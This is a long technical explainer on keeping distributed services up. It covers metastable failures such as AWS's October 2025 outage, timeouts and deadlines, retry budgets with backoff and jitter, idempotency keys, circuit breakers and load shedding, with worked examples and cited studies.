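Other systems then had to work through the backlog. Network Manager, which sends network settings to new virtual servers, fell behind, so from 6:21 am some servers started without a working connection. The health-check system for AWS's load balancers brought these servers into service before their connections worked. Checks on healthy equipment alternated between failing and passing, so load balancers and servers kept dropping in and out of service. The extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered an automatic switch between groups of data centres, which removed more working capacity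 and left some applications without enough.

Engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9:36 am, which returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. They began lifting the limits on EC2 requests at 11:23 am, and the main event ended at 2:20 pm. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove and to test DWFM's recovery process.

The outage was only partly metastable. The missing DNS addresses were an ordinary fault that lasted until engineers repaired it. The queue of lease renewals was the clearest metastable part, because the renewals were still preventing one another from finishing after DynamoDB was working again.

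### How engineers end a metastable failure

Fixing the trigger isn't enough, so engineers have to break the loop that keeps the service down. They usually do this by cutting the load, and they may have to cut it below its normal level. In a simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, a server that could handle 10 requests a second was still stuck 600 seconds after a surge had ended and the load had returned to 9.5. It recovered quickly when they cut the load to 8.

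The longer requests wait, the more clients must reduce their traffic for the service to recover. In the retry storm described above, when the wait exceeds four steps, each request arrives twice, so the backlog can shrink only if clients send fewer than 17.5 new requests per step. When each request arrives three times, the limit falls below 12. Engineers who don't know how strong the feedback is will often cut traffic too little at first.

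This happened at Twitter during a test at peak load, according to Huang and colleagues. A surge lengthened the queue, which made the server spend more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of unused memory. That slowed requests and lengthened the queue further. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its level before the failure, but garbage collection still took longer than before and the success rate kept falling. It stayed below target until they restarted the service.

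A restart works because it discards the queue, including requests whose senders gave up long ago. But it also discards requests that somebody still wants, and it can empty the caches. If all the servers restart together and immediately receive full traffic, they may become overloaded again. It is safer to restart them in groups and let traffic back gradually, much as AWS restarted selected DWFM machines and took more than two hours to lift its limits on EC2.

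Adding capacity can help, and engineers did so in several of the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected, usually while also cutting load. But there must be enough new capacity to handle the amplified load. In their database experiment, attempts rose to about three times the normal rate, so a few extra servers would have made little difference. Capacity added in the wrong place can do harm, since extra web servers send more requests to an already overloaded database. *RetryGuard* (2025) shows that automatic scaling can also contribute to a retry storm when separate programs adjust the size of each layer of a service, because the layers' capacities can become mismatched.

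New capacity may also be unavailable when a service needs it. On the morning of 20 October 2025, failed health checks led AWS to remove servers behind Lambda, its service that runs customers' code on demand. EC2 could not reliably replace them, so engineers held back Lambda's background work to leave room for requests that needed an immediate answer.

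## When should a program wait, retry or give up?

When a dependency doesn't respond, the program that called it can keep waiting, send the request again, or stop and return an error. Waiting too long ties up threads, and retrying too often can flood the dependency with requests (a retry storm), so engineers set limits on both in advance.

### Choosing a timeout

A timeout is the longest time a program waits for an answer. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing it from the dependency's measured response times. Engineers first decide what share of healthy calls they are willing to cut off by mistake, such as 0.1%, then set the timeout at the matching percentile, here the 99.9th.

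Suppose the online shop's payment service answers 99.9% of calls within two seconds. With a two-second timeout, a web server that makes 20 payment calls a second gives up on a healthy call about once every 50 seconds. If the payment service hangs, the stuck calls occupy 20 × 2 = 40 threads. The server has 200 threads and its other requests need 8, so customers can still browse. With a 30-second timeout, the stuck calls would need 600 threads, and customers could no longer browse once all 200 were occupied.

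Engineers need to adjust this rule for clients that connect over the internet, to allow for slow networks. They also need to add a margin when response times hardly vary. If a typical response takes 10 milliseconds and the 99.9th percentile is 12, a slowdown of 3 milliseconds would make most calls time out.

A timeout may also cover more work than engineers expect. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, which worked well except just after a new release, when new servers had to set up secure connections, which took longer. Engineers first raised the timeout, then changed the servers to open their connections before receiving traffic.

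A timeout can become too short as a system grows. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an outage in September 2015. DynamoDB's storage servers regularly requested their data assignments from an internal metadata service. If the response took too long, they stopped serving customers and retried. A popular new feature had made some of these responses much larger. After a brief network disruption, many servers sent requests at once and the responses exceeded the time limit. The retries slowed the metadata service so much that servers unaffected by the disruption also stopped serving customers, and about 55% of customers' requests failed. Engineers couldn't add capacity to the metadata service until they paused the servers' requests to it, almost three hours after the disruption.

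The same outage revealed a timeout that was too long. Logging in to AWS's web console involved a call that relied on DynamoDB. The login could go ahead even if this call failed, but it waited tens of seconds for an answer.

### Deadlines and cancellation

One user action often causes a chain of calls, and timeouts chosen separately for each call can conflict. In an example from Google, server A gives server B 10 seconds to respond. B takes 8 seconds to start processing the request, then calls server C with a fixed timeout of 20 seconds. C takes the call from its queue after 5 seconds and starts work, although A gave up 3 seconds earlier.

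Deadline propagation prevents this waste. The first server sets a time by which the whole request must finish, and every later call carries that deadline. If server A allows 30 seconds and uses 7 before calling server B, B has 23 left. If B uses 4 before calling server C, C has 19. Each server checks the deadline before each stage of its work and stops if it has passed. Google makes an exception for long catch-up jobs that save their progress at intervals. These should check the deadline just after saving, so that the work isn't lost if the deadline has passed.

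A request can also fail before its deadline if one essential call fails permanently. Other calls made for that request may then continue until time runs out. Programs can avoid this by cancelling those calls and any further calls they have triggered. Cancellation also limits the extra work caused by "hedged requests", in which a client sends a second copy of a slow request to another server. The client uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other copy.

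### What retries cost

Retries work well against brief, random faults. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a program makes at most n attempts. The request fails only if every attempt fails, which has probability pⁿ. The program makes a second attempt only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on, so the expected number of attempts is:

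1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p)

With at most three attempts, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Expected attempts per request | Requests that still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 3 | 100% |

Retries therefore add almost no load when failures are rare, and the most load when every attempt fails. (When p is 100%, the fraction is undefined, but the sum equals n.) Attempts also aren't independent during overload, because extra attempts make others more likely to fail.

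When several layers of a system retry, their attempts multiply. In Google's example, a database is overloaded, and the backend, frontend and browser code each make up to four attempts, so one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls. In Amazon's example, five layers that each make three attempts can multiply the load by 243.

These figures are worst cases, but much smaller increases can do harm. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services that each retried up to three times. When a network fault affected three of the services, the paper's formula predicted about ten times the normal load, but the simulated load rose to only 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues rejected the excess. Even so, only 41.5% of requests succeeded, compared with 55.4% without retries, because retries took queue places from new requests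 and many of those retries had no chance of succeeding.

One remedy is to retry at a single layer. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends retrying at the layer directly above the one that rejected the request. If that layer's retries fail, it returns an error that means higher layers should not retry. Amazon also generally prefers retrying at a single point, but warns that retrying at the top layer can repeat work that lower layers have already finished.

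### Backoff and jitter

With exponential backoff, a program doubles its wait after each failed attempt, up to a maximum. Jitter makes the wait random. AWS's *Retry behavior* documents the rule in its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programmers use to call AWS. AWS made this version the default on 10 November 2026, though availability varies by SDK. The wait before a retry is:

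delay = random number from 0 to 1 × min(20 seconds, base × 2ʳ)

Here r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for a transient error, such as a dropped connection, and one second if the service rejected the request because of a rate limit.

| Retry | Longest wait, transient error | Longest wait, rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 1 s |
| 2 | 100 ms | 2 s |
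| 3 | 200 ms | 4 s |
| 4 | 400 ms | 8 s |
| 5 | 800 ms | 16 s |
| 6 | 1.6 s | 20 s |

The average wait is half the longest. Most AWS clients make only three attempts by default, so they use just the first two rows.

Jitter varies the delay before each retry so that clients don't all retry at the same time. If 1,000 clients receive a transient error at the same moment and each waits exactly 50 milliseconds, all 1,000 retries arrive together. If jitter spreads the retries evenly over 50 milliseconds, about 20 arrive per millisecond. Amazon also adds jitter to scheduled jobs, since many machines otherwise send requests in the first few seconds of a minute. Each machine gets its own delay, which stays the same on every run, so any overload recurs in a pattern engineers can recognise.

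Backoff reduces load if a fixed group of clients each wait for an answer before sending another request. It helps much less if new clients keep arriving. In another of Google's examples, 10,100 new requests a second reach a server that can handle 10,000. The 100 that fail in the first second are retried in the next, so 10,200 requests arrive in that second and 10,300 in the one after. A longer wait would slow this growth, but the server would still receive 100 more new requests each second than it can handle.

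The limit on attempts eventually stops the growth. Lavi, Tavori and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Microservice Requests via Retries*, give a formula for the load at which it settles:

capacity = new requests × (1 − sⁿ)

Here s is the chance that the server rejects an attempt. With Google's limit of ten attempts, s is about 63%, and the server receives about 27,000 attempts a second. A load that began 1% above the server's capacity has grown to 2.7 times that capacity. With a limit of three attempts, the load settles at about 12,700 attempts a second. Both results assume that rejecting a request uses none of the server's capacity, so a real server may do worse.

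Experiments in *RetryGuard* show that retries achieve little during a lasting overload. After a surge in traffic, a DynamoDB database took nearly 20 minutes to add enough capacity. Under AWS's oldest retry rules, the calling program made about two retries per request, and 19.8% of requests still failed. The researchers' controller, which turns off retries when failures persist but still allows first attempts, had a rejection rate of 18.8% at about a tenth of the cost.

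### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits both the number of retries for each request and the total number of retries. Google allows up to three attempts per request, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a service rejects most requests, the per-request limit alone lets the load grow to almost three times its normal level. Adding the 10% limit keeps the load to about 1.1 times normal.

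With a 10% retry budget at each of three layers, the load on the lowest layer grows to at most about 1.33 times normal (1.1³). Without a budget, four attempts at each layer could multiply the load by 64. The budget limits the average across all requests, so a single request that keeps failing can still cause many calls.

AWS's SDKs use a token bucket instead of a percentage. Each client starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after a transient error and 5 after a rate-limit rejection. A request that succeeds at the first attempt adds one token, and a successful retry returns the tokens it used. When the tokens run out, the client stops retrying but still sends first attempts. In a complete outage, 500 tokens allow 35 retries after transient errors, down from 100 before AWS raised the deduction from 5 tokens to 14 in 2026.

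According to AWS, the bucket starts to drain when more than about 22% of requests have sustained transient failures. That figure matches a calculation in which each attempt has an independent 22% chance of failing. If some requests instead fail on all three attempts and the rest succeed on the first, each failed request uses 28 tokens and each success restores one. The bucket then drains when more than 3.4% of requests, or one in 29, fail. Retries may therefore stop at a failure rate well below 22%.

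Budgets can also favour important requests. Lavi and colleagues propose giving these more attempts than the rest, which changes the mix of requests served but doesn't add capacity. In their example, important requests made up half of the traffic during an overload but about 85% of successful completions.

### When repeating a request is dangerous

When a payment call times out, the web server can't determine whether the payment service charged the card. The network may have lost the request or the reply, or the payment service may still be working. If the charge went through and the web server simply repeats the request, the customer pays twice. Repeating a deletion can also do harm. If a request to "delete the oldest backup" succeeded, repeating it deletes another backup. If the request names the backup, as in "delete backup 812", repeating it deletes nothing more.

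An idempotent operation has the same effect whether a program carries it out once or several times. Services can make a payment idempotent with an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended action:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's web server creates a key for the purchase and saves it with the order.
2. The web server sends the same key with every attempt.
3. If the payment service has no record of the key, it charges the card and stores the key with the result.
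4. If it already has the key, it returns the stored result without charging again.

The payment service must save the charge and the key in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a charge without a key, and the next attempt would charge the card again. The web server must also reuse the same key when it retries, since a new key would give no protection. Amazon EC2 accepts such keys with requests to start virtual servers.

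*RetryBench* (2026) notes that the guarantee from the payments company Stripe depends on how long the company keeps keys and whether repeated requests have matching parameters. If a service has deleted a key, it may treat a late retry as a new purchase.

Recent tests on AI agents support checking for repeated requests in the service that receives them. These agents are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. In *UndoBench* (2026), 960 runs produced no duplicate effects once every service endpoint recognised repeated requests.

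Preventing duplicates doesn't show whether the original request succeeded. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested agents when replies from their tools were lost or late. Three simpler designs each repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full design never did. Another version kept the protection against duplicates but had no step to check unfinished actions after a crash, and it left uncertain outcomes unresolved. In the shop, a key prevents a second charge, but a web server that crashes during payment must still check whether the first charge succeeded.

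### Retry bugs in real software

Retry code is easy to get wrong and hard to test. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, presented at the operating systems conference SOSP, examined 70 retry bugs in popular open-source Java systems. The bugs fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Whether to retry (36%).** Elasticsearch, a search engine, kept trying to save the results of jobs that users had cancelled. HBase, a database, made the opposite mistake. An updated library introduced a new temporary error, and for over a year HBase didn't retry it.
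- **When to retry (33%).** Ten bugs involved retries without any delay, and 13 involved problems with the limit on retries. One file system stopped only when the number of retries equalled a configured limit, so a negative limit made it retry forever.
- **How to retry (31%).** When HBase failed partway through writing a set of files, it didn't remove the files already written. They made every later attempt fail too.

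Only 0.1% to 0.5% of these systems' automated tests concerned retries, and most of those covered a small part of the retry code. The researchers built a tool, Wasabi, that reruns existing tests while making selected calls fail once or 100 times. It also analyses source code, partly with the language model GPT-4. Wasabi reported 191 problems in eight applications, and the researchers judged 109 of them to be real bugs. Testing found 42 of these bugs and code analysis found 87, including 20 that both found. Only five of the 109 concerned how to retry, although such bugs made up almost a third of the original sample, so Wasabi probably misses many of them.

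Mehan and Saluja searched 200 open-source Python projects for retry settings and found 113, spread across 23 projects. 31% of the settings had no delay between attempts, and only one used jitter. Among the 73 that specified a number of retries, 44% allowed more than five. The sample is uneven because three projects accounted for 44% of the settings. It is also incomplete, since a closer, tool-assisted check found retry code in 10 of 30 projects where the search had detected none. The search also misses retries that a library such as an AWS SDK performs by default, so jitter is probably more common in running software than one setting in 113 suggests.

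## How does a circuit breaker work, and when does it help?

A program with a retry budget still sends every first attempt to a failing dependency. A circuit breaker temporarily stops those attempts too, so the program doesn't tie up threads waiting for responses that won't come, and an overloaded dependency has time to recover.

### Closed, open and half-open

A breaker has three states. The names follow the electrical device, so calls pass when the breaker is closed and stop when it is open. When it is half-open, a few trial calls test whether the dependency has recovered. TChannel's engineers found this jargon so unhelpful that they call the states "healthy" and "unhealthy" instead. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* gives a rule for each change of state:

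| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Too many recent calls have failed |
| Open | Half-open | The waiting time has passed |
| Half-open | Closed | Enough trial calls have succeeded, and the failure count restarts at zero |
| Half-open | Open | A trial call has failed, and the waiting time starts again |

In pseudocode, with one trial call at a time:

```
call(request):
    if state is OPEN and now - opened_at >= wait:
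        state = HALF_OPEN; successes = 0
    if state is OPEN, or state is HALF_OPEN and a trial is running:
        return an error at once

    trial = (state is HALF_OPEN)
    result = send(request)              # a timeout is a failure
    if trial:
        if result is a failure:
            state = OPEN; opened_at = now
        else:
            successes = successes + 1
            if successes = trials_needed:
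                state = CLOSED; clear the window
    else if state is CLOSED:
        add result to the window
        if calls in window >= minimum and failure share > threshold:
            state = OPEN; opened_at = now
    return result
```

Some breakers send a health check instead of risking a customer's request, and some wait longer after each failed trial. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, recommends also letting operators open and close a breaker by hand.

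### Choosing the settings

Default settings differ widely. Spring's *Circuit Breaker* documents the default window, minimum and threshold for Netflix's Hystrix library, and an answer in the programmers' forum thread *hystrix custom circuit breaker and recovery logic* gives its default waiting time. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) lists the defaults for the .NET programming platform.

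| Setting | Hystrix | .NET | TChannel's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement window | 10 s | 30 s | 1 s |
| Minimum calls in the window | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Failure threshold | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Wait before a trial | 5 s | 5 s | 1 s |

The number of successful trial calls needed to close the breaker also varies. Hystrix requires one, while TChannel's example requires one a second for five seconds.

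A long window smooths out brief errors, but it still contains many old successes when an outage begins, so the breaker opens later. The minimum number of calls keeps the breaker from opening on too little evidence. Suppose a dependency normally fails 5% of calls at random and the breaker opens at 10%. In a sample of 10 calls, a single failure is enough to open it, which happens about 40% of the time. In a sample of 100, opening it takes at least ten failures, which happens about 3% of the time.

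A high minimum can also leave a breaker inactive, because each server usually keeps its own breaker and counts only its own calls. A server that makes two calls a second makes 60 in a 30-second window, which is too few for its breaker to open under the .NET defaults. Microsoft advises engineers to adjust the settings until "coverage", the share of windows with enough calls, exceeds 50%.

The threshold is the hardest setting to choose. Microsoft recommends starting at 50% or higher, although its default is 10%. *Failure Mitigation for Microservices* (Ma and Ranney, 2023) describes the problem at the food delivery company DoorDash. It sees no good way to determine the threshold, because some services are still worth calling when half of the calls fail, and an open breaker makes them unreachable. The waiting time is easier to adjust. The breaker refuses calls after the dependency has recovered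 if the wait is too long, and keeps switching between states if it is too short.

Engineers must also decide which errors count as failures. Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Method Overloading the Circuit*, report two mistakes at DoorDash. In one, a bot crawling the website sent malformed requests. An internal service correctly rejected them, but the calling service turned the rejections into general server errors. A breaker further up the call chain counted these errors and opened, which caused an outage for other users. In the other, a program called several services in parallel and cancelled the remaining calls when one failed. A breaker counted the cancellations as failures and cut off a service that had not failed.

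### One outage with Hystrix's defaults

Suppose one of the online shop's web servers makes 20 payment calls a second, each taking a tenth of a second, and the payment service hangs for 14 seconds. Hystrix's default timeout is one second, according to Apache's *Hystrix EIP*. (Hystrix can also limit the threads that each dependency may hold, which this example leaves out.)

| Seconds | What happens | Threads held with breaker | Threads held without |
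|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service hangs. The window contains 200 successes. | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | The first calls time out. | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | The window contains 140 successes and 40 timeouts (22%). | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | It contains 100 successes and 80 timeouts (44%). | 20 | 20 |
| 5.5 | It contains 90 of each, and the next timeout opens the breaker. | 20 | 20 |
| 6.5 | The last waiting calls have timed out. | 0 | 20 |
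| 10.5 | The breaker lets one trial call through. | 1 | 20 |
| 11.5 | The trial times out, and the breaker opens again. | 0 | 20 |
| 14 | The service recovers. | 0 | 20, soon falling to 2 |
| 16.5 | A second trial succeeds, and the breaker closes. | 1, then 2 | 2 |

The breaker frees 20 of the server's 200 threads, and customers get an error at once instead of after a second. During the outage, the payment service receives one call every six seconds instead of 120, which helps it recover if overload caused the hang. But the breaker also refuses about 50 checkouts that would have succeeded, because they arrive between the service's recovery and the second trial.

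Most of the protection in this example comes from the one-second timeout. With the 30-second timeout from the earlier example, all 200 threads would be stuck after about 10 seconds, and the breaker would not count its first failure until 20 seconds later. A breaker is more valuable when a dependency needs a long timeout or receives a large share of the calls. With 100 payment calls a second and a two-second timeout, a hang would occupy all 200 threads until the breaker opened.

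Netflix no longer actively develops Hystrix. It recommends the open-source library resilience4j for new projects, and Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes resilience4j as a default choice for Java programs. Fixed settings like those in the table don't adjust to a service's measured performance, so Netflix has shifted its attention to adaptive limits that do.

### Envoy's limits and the removal of bad servers

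Envoy, a widely used program that forwards calls between services, has a feature called circuit breaking that works differently. According to Envoy's *Circuit breaking*, the feature caps the number of connections, waiting requests, active requests and active retries for a group of servers. The default cap is 1,024 connections. The feature doesn't count failures and has no half-open state, so a new request can pass as soon as an earlier one finishes.

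Calls to a slow dependency can reach a cap on active requests even if traffic doesn't increase. By Little's law, a cap of 1,000 active requests allows 10,000 requests a second if each takes 0.1 seconds, but only 1,000 a second if each takes one second.

*DoorDash's May 12th Outage* (Sokol, 2022) describes how this happened at DoorDash. Routine maintenance slowed the delivery database, so requests stayed open longer and callers retried. The open requests and retries used up Envoy's connection and request limits, which DoorDash had left at their defaults. Several services shared those limits, so Envoy also rejected calls unrelated to deliveries. DoorDash's website began to fail, although it had no obvious dependency on the database. The outage lasted three and a half hours, and engineers spent part of that time searching for a cause among failures in many unrelated services. DoorDash has since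 effectively disabled the shared limits.

A third mechanism removes individual broken servers. If one of a dependency's 20 servers is broken, about 5% of calls fail, and a breaker with any of the thresholds above stays closed. A load balancer fixes the problem by removing only the broken server. DoorDash relies on health checks for this, and its programs retry a failed call at least once, so the second attempt usually reaches a working server. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore see breakers mainly as protection against failures that switching servers can't avoid, such as a bug in the code they all run.

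### When only part of a dependency fails

In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) argues that circuit breakers conflict with the design of modern distributed systems. Large databases split their data into partitions so that one can fail while the others keep working, but a breaker for the whole database has to treat it as either working or failed.

Suppose a database has ten equally busy partitions and one fails, so 10% of calls fail. A breaker with a 50% threshold stays closed and does nothing, while one with a 10% threshold can open and refuse all calls, including the 90% that would have succeeded. The same applies to a service split into cells.

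The resulting outage may be intermittent. A trial call has a 90% chance of reaching a healthy partition, and if it does, the breaker may close again. At 20 calls a second, the breaker takes five seconds to reach the .NET minimum of 100 calls, so it could spend about half its time open. Requiring five successful trials in a row would prolong the outage, because all five reach healthy partitions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

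A high threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because a partition often fails when its data suddenly becomes popular. If the failing partition receives 60% of all calls, even a breaker with a 50% threshold opens and cuts off the other 40%.

### Smaller breakers

One solution is to give each partition or function its own breaker. DoorDash's library keeps a separate breaker for each operation a service offers. TChannel's design has one for every combination of calling program and operation, so a mistake in one caller doesn't cut off the others. But this design creates so many breakers that TChannel's engineers expect them to be hard to control by hand.

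Even a breaker for a single method can be too broad. Meiklejohn and colleagues give an example, based on a real DoorDash bug, in which the same method cancels both takeout and delivery orders. If cancelling takeout orders fails, the method's breaker stops both kinds of cancellation. They propose breakers that also take into account a call's arguments or the chain of calls that led to it, but they report no tests of these designs in production.

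Using a breaker for each partition requires the client to know which partition a call will reach. Brooker argues that clients usually don't know this and mostly shouldn't, since it would tie them to the internal design of the service they call. Each breaker also has fewer calls from which to detect a failure. At 20 calls a second spread evenly over ten partitions, each breaker handles 60 calls in 30 seconds, which is below the default minimum in .NET. Lowering that minimum causes more false trips.

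A breaker can also block only retries and let every first attempt through. It then can't turn a partial outage into a complete one, but it also can't free threads that first attempts are holding. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated this design with 100 clients, each keeping its own count. The breakers began to trip at about half the expected failure rate, because some clients happened to see more failures than others. With the same traffic spread across 1,000 clients, they tripped even earlier. Token buckets instead allowed too many retries, because each client started with a full bucket and emptied it too slowly. The simulated service failed calls at random regardless of load, so the results show how accurately each method reacts to failures but not whether it prevents overload.

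### Reopening without a flood

Breakers on many servers tend to open at about the same time during an outage, and they can also close together. Suppose 100 web servers each make 20 calls a second to a service that has just restarted with an empty cache and can handle only 500 calls a second. Each server's breaker lets one trial call through, all 100 succeed, and the breakers close. The servers then send 2,000 calls a second, which overloads the service, and the breakers open again.

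The half-open state therefore limits the trial calls but not the traffic that follows them. DoorDash's breaker lets traffic back gradually, which gives the service time to warm up. Adding jitter to the waiting time would also help, for the same reason it helps with retries. Neither measure solves the partition problem, and gradual reopening makes it slightly worse because calls to healthy partitions also have to wait.

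### Refusing calls in proportion

Google uses a method without separate states, called adaptive throttling. Each client keeps two counts for the last two minutes: the requests its program wanted to send, and the requests that the backend (the service it calls) accepted. The client refuses a new request with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

where K is usually 2. Suppose a client had 1,000 requests in the last two minutes and the backend, which is overloaded, accepted 300. The client refuses the next request with probability

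(1,000 − 2 × 300) / 1,001 ≈ 40%

It then sends about 600 requests every two minutes. If the backend can still accept 300, it rejects the other 300. With K = 1.1, the client would refuse 67% and send only about 330, which spares the backend more work. Google generally prefers 2 because the extra requests let the client detect sooner that the backend has recovered. Its engineers report that the method works well in practice and keeps request rates stable even in large overloads, though they publish no comparison with a circuit breaker.

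Throttling works well when one partition in ten fails. The backend accepts 900 of 1,000 requests, so the formula gives a refusal rate of zero. But if a partition that rejects everything receives 60% of the traffic, throttling has the same weakness as a breaker. The backend accepts 400 requests, and the client starts refusing 20% at random. It then sends 800, of which 320 succeed, so the refusal rate rises to 36%. Refusing requests that would have succeeded lowers the number of accepts, which raises the refusal rate again, until the client sends almost nothing.

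Recovery from a complete outage can also be slow. After two minutes without an accepted request, the formula lets each client send only about one request every two minutes, however busy it is. Google warns that the method may not suit clients that send requests only occasionally, because they have little recent information about the backend.

### Evidence from experiments and outages

Few published experiments isolate the effect of a circuit breaker. *Resilient Microservices* (Mohammad, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found that overly strict thresholds reduce throughput. It also includes a small simulation in which a program received 200 requests a second for a minute while its dependency's response time rose from 300 to 1,500 milliseconds.

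| Method | 99th-percentile latency | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff without jitter | 2,600 ms | 17% |
| Backoff with jitter | 1,400 ms | 6% |
| Limited retries and a circuit breaker | 1,100 ms | 3% |

This is weak evidence for breakers. The best result came from combining a breaker with a limit on retries, so either could have caused the improvement. Most of the reduction in errors came from jitter alone. The latency is also hard to interpret. If 99% of requests finished within 1,100 milliseconds, almost none can have waited for a dependency that took 1,500, yet only 3% failed. The slowdown may have been brief, or the simulation may not have counted refused calls as errors.

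Production reports don't compare what happened with what would have happened without a breaker, but they do show where one can't help much. On 9 July 2025, a DoorDash database began using an inefficient index and ran out of resources. *Our response to the July 9, 2025 incident and steps forward* (Czabator, Tortorelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the circuit breaker for the service used by delivery workers opened at 1:47 am. The workers could no longer start shifts or accept deliveries, so the company stopped taking orders, and the disruption lasted several hours. The breaker may have protected the database from further load, but deliveries couldn't continue without the service behind it. DoorDash is now trying to remove such dependencies, for example by letting workers complete deliveries even when the shift functions are down.

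## What should a service do with more work than it can handle?

Retry limits and circuit breakers work only if the programs calling a service have them, and even first attempts can exceed what the service can handle. Suppose a server completes 1,000 requests a second in order of arrival, but 1,200 arrive each second and each client gives up after waiting one second. The queue grows by 200 requests a second. After five seconds it contains 1,000 requests, so a new one waits a full second. From about then on, the server still completes 1,000 requests a second, but the clients have already given up, so its goodput (the rate of useful responses) is zero.

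Requests stay slow after the surge ends. After a minute, the queue contains 12,000 requests. If traffic then falls to 900 a second, the queue shrinks by only 100 a second, so new requests wait at least a second for almost two more minutes. If clients retry, the service may not recover at all, which would be a metastable failure.

If the server had refused 200 requests a second from the start, its goodput would have stayed at 1,000. Load shedding means refusing some requests on purpose so that the server can answer the rest. Here, five customers in six would have received an answer instead of none.

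### Measuring overload

A server has to detect overload before it can shed load. The simplest measure is the number of requests per second, but some requests need far more work than others. *How Uber Conquered Database Overload* (Vaidya, Deshpande and Ma, 2026) describes a quota system that failed for this reason. It counted a query that searched a whole table and returned one row the same as a query that read only that row. Airbnb instead weights requests to one of its databases by the estimated work each one needs. Google mostly measures processor use, partly because a shortage of memory often makes the processor do more work.

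Queue length is a better measure than request counts, but the wait it represents depends on the server's speed. If the server completes 1,000 requests a second, a queue limit of 500 keeps the wait to half a second. If requests start to take more work and the server completes only 250 a second, the same queue takes two seconds to clear, and every client times out before getting an answer.

A service can decide which requests to discard by how long they have waited. In *Fail at Scale*, Maurer explains how Facebook did this by adapting a networking method called controlled delay (CoDel). If the queue has been empty at some point in the last 100 milliseconds, a request may wait up to 100 milliseconds. If it hasn't, the server is probably facing a lasting overload, and it discards new requests that wait longer than 5 milliseconds. This allows short bursts but prevents a permanent queue. According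 to Maurer, these two settings suited many different services without adjustment. Fixed waits worked less well for Uber's databases, because clients whose requests had timed out together also retried together, causing repeated waves of overload.

A server can also limit concurrency, the number of requests in progress, which by Little's law rises when requests slow down. The right limit is hard to set by hand. *Using load shedding to avoid overload* describes Yanacek's attempt to choose a default for Amazon's services. If the limit was too low, servers refused requests they could have handled, and if it was too high, they could become unresponsive. Even a good limit became wrong when the workload changed.

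An adaptive concurrency limit adjusts itself to a server's capacity, so nobody has to calculate that capacity. *Metronome* (2026) applies a rule from internet congestion control to servers for real-time AI models. The controller raises the limit by a small fixed amount while responses are fast and cuts it by a percentage when response times approach the acceptable maximum. This works only if responses slow down as load rises. If memory fills up without slowing responses, the controller keeps raising the limit until memory runs out and the server fails.

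A server's own measurements can also miss overload elsewhere. In Uber's databases, one server accepts changes to the data and two others copy them. The first may need to refuse requests because the copies are falling behind, even if it has spare capacity. Uber now combines such signals in one load shedder, Cinnamon. Compared with an older rate limiter, Cinnamon raised average throughput during overload from 3,000 to 5,400 requests a second and cut 99th-percentile latency for one type of write from 3.1 seconds to 1.0. These are Uber's own before-and-after figures, and they don't show how much each change contributed.

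### Refusing early and cheaply

Refusing a request also takes work. Suppose a refusal costs a tenth as much as an answer. If A requests arrive each second at the server from the first example, its goodput is:

goodput = (1,000 − 0.1 × A) / 0.9

| Requests arriving per second | Answered in time |
|---|---|
| 1,200 | 978 |
| 5,000 | 556 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

When requests reach ten times its capacity, the server does nothing but refuse them. Google notes that refusing a very simple request, such as looking up a value in memory, can take almost as much work as answering it.

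A load balancer or the operating system can refuse requests before they reach the program, which takes less computing work. But these outer layers have less information about each request, so they may refuse important ones, and engineers learn less about what was refused. Amazon therefore refuses requests both in the program and in the layers in front of it. The program refuses what it can and records the details, while the outer layers protect it from extreme surges. Yanacek advises testing a service far beyond the load at which it breaks, because a forgotten log message can make each refusal use a lot of resources.

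Servers should also discard requests whose clients have left and requests that have too little time left to finish. In the first example, a server that checked only whether the client had left would always start on requests that had waited almost a second, and many of its answers would arrive slightly too late. Some Amazon services estimate how long each request will take, but the estimate can be far off because the server doesn't know in advance whether the answer is in its cache.

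Load shedding can make overload harder to detect. If a service refuses 60% of its requests and each refusal takes a millisecond, its median latency is a millisecond even if successful requests are slow. Shedding can also stop automatic scaling. If servers start refusing requests at 70% processor use and the autoscaler adds servers only above that level, it won't add any.

### Accepting work without starting it

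A service can make requests wait before it starts work on them, a form of admission control. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) tested this on servers that run language models for AI agents. Each agent's session takes up cache memory, so when too many sessions are active, they push one another's data out and the server has to recompute it. During a sustained overload, admission control cut the average number of active sessions from 852 to 252. It refused 82 sessions, and goodput rose by 25%. With a smaller cache, the gain was only 8%. Applying the control all the time was worse than adapting it to the load, because it held back sessions the servers could have handled.

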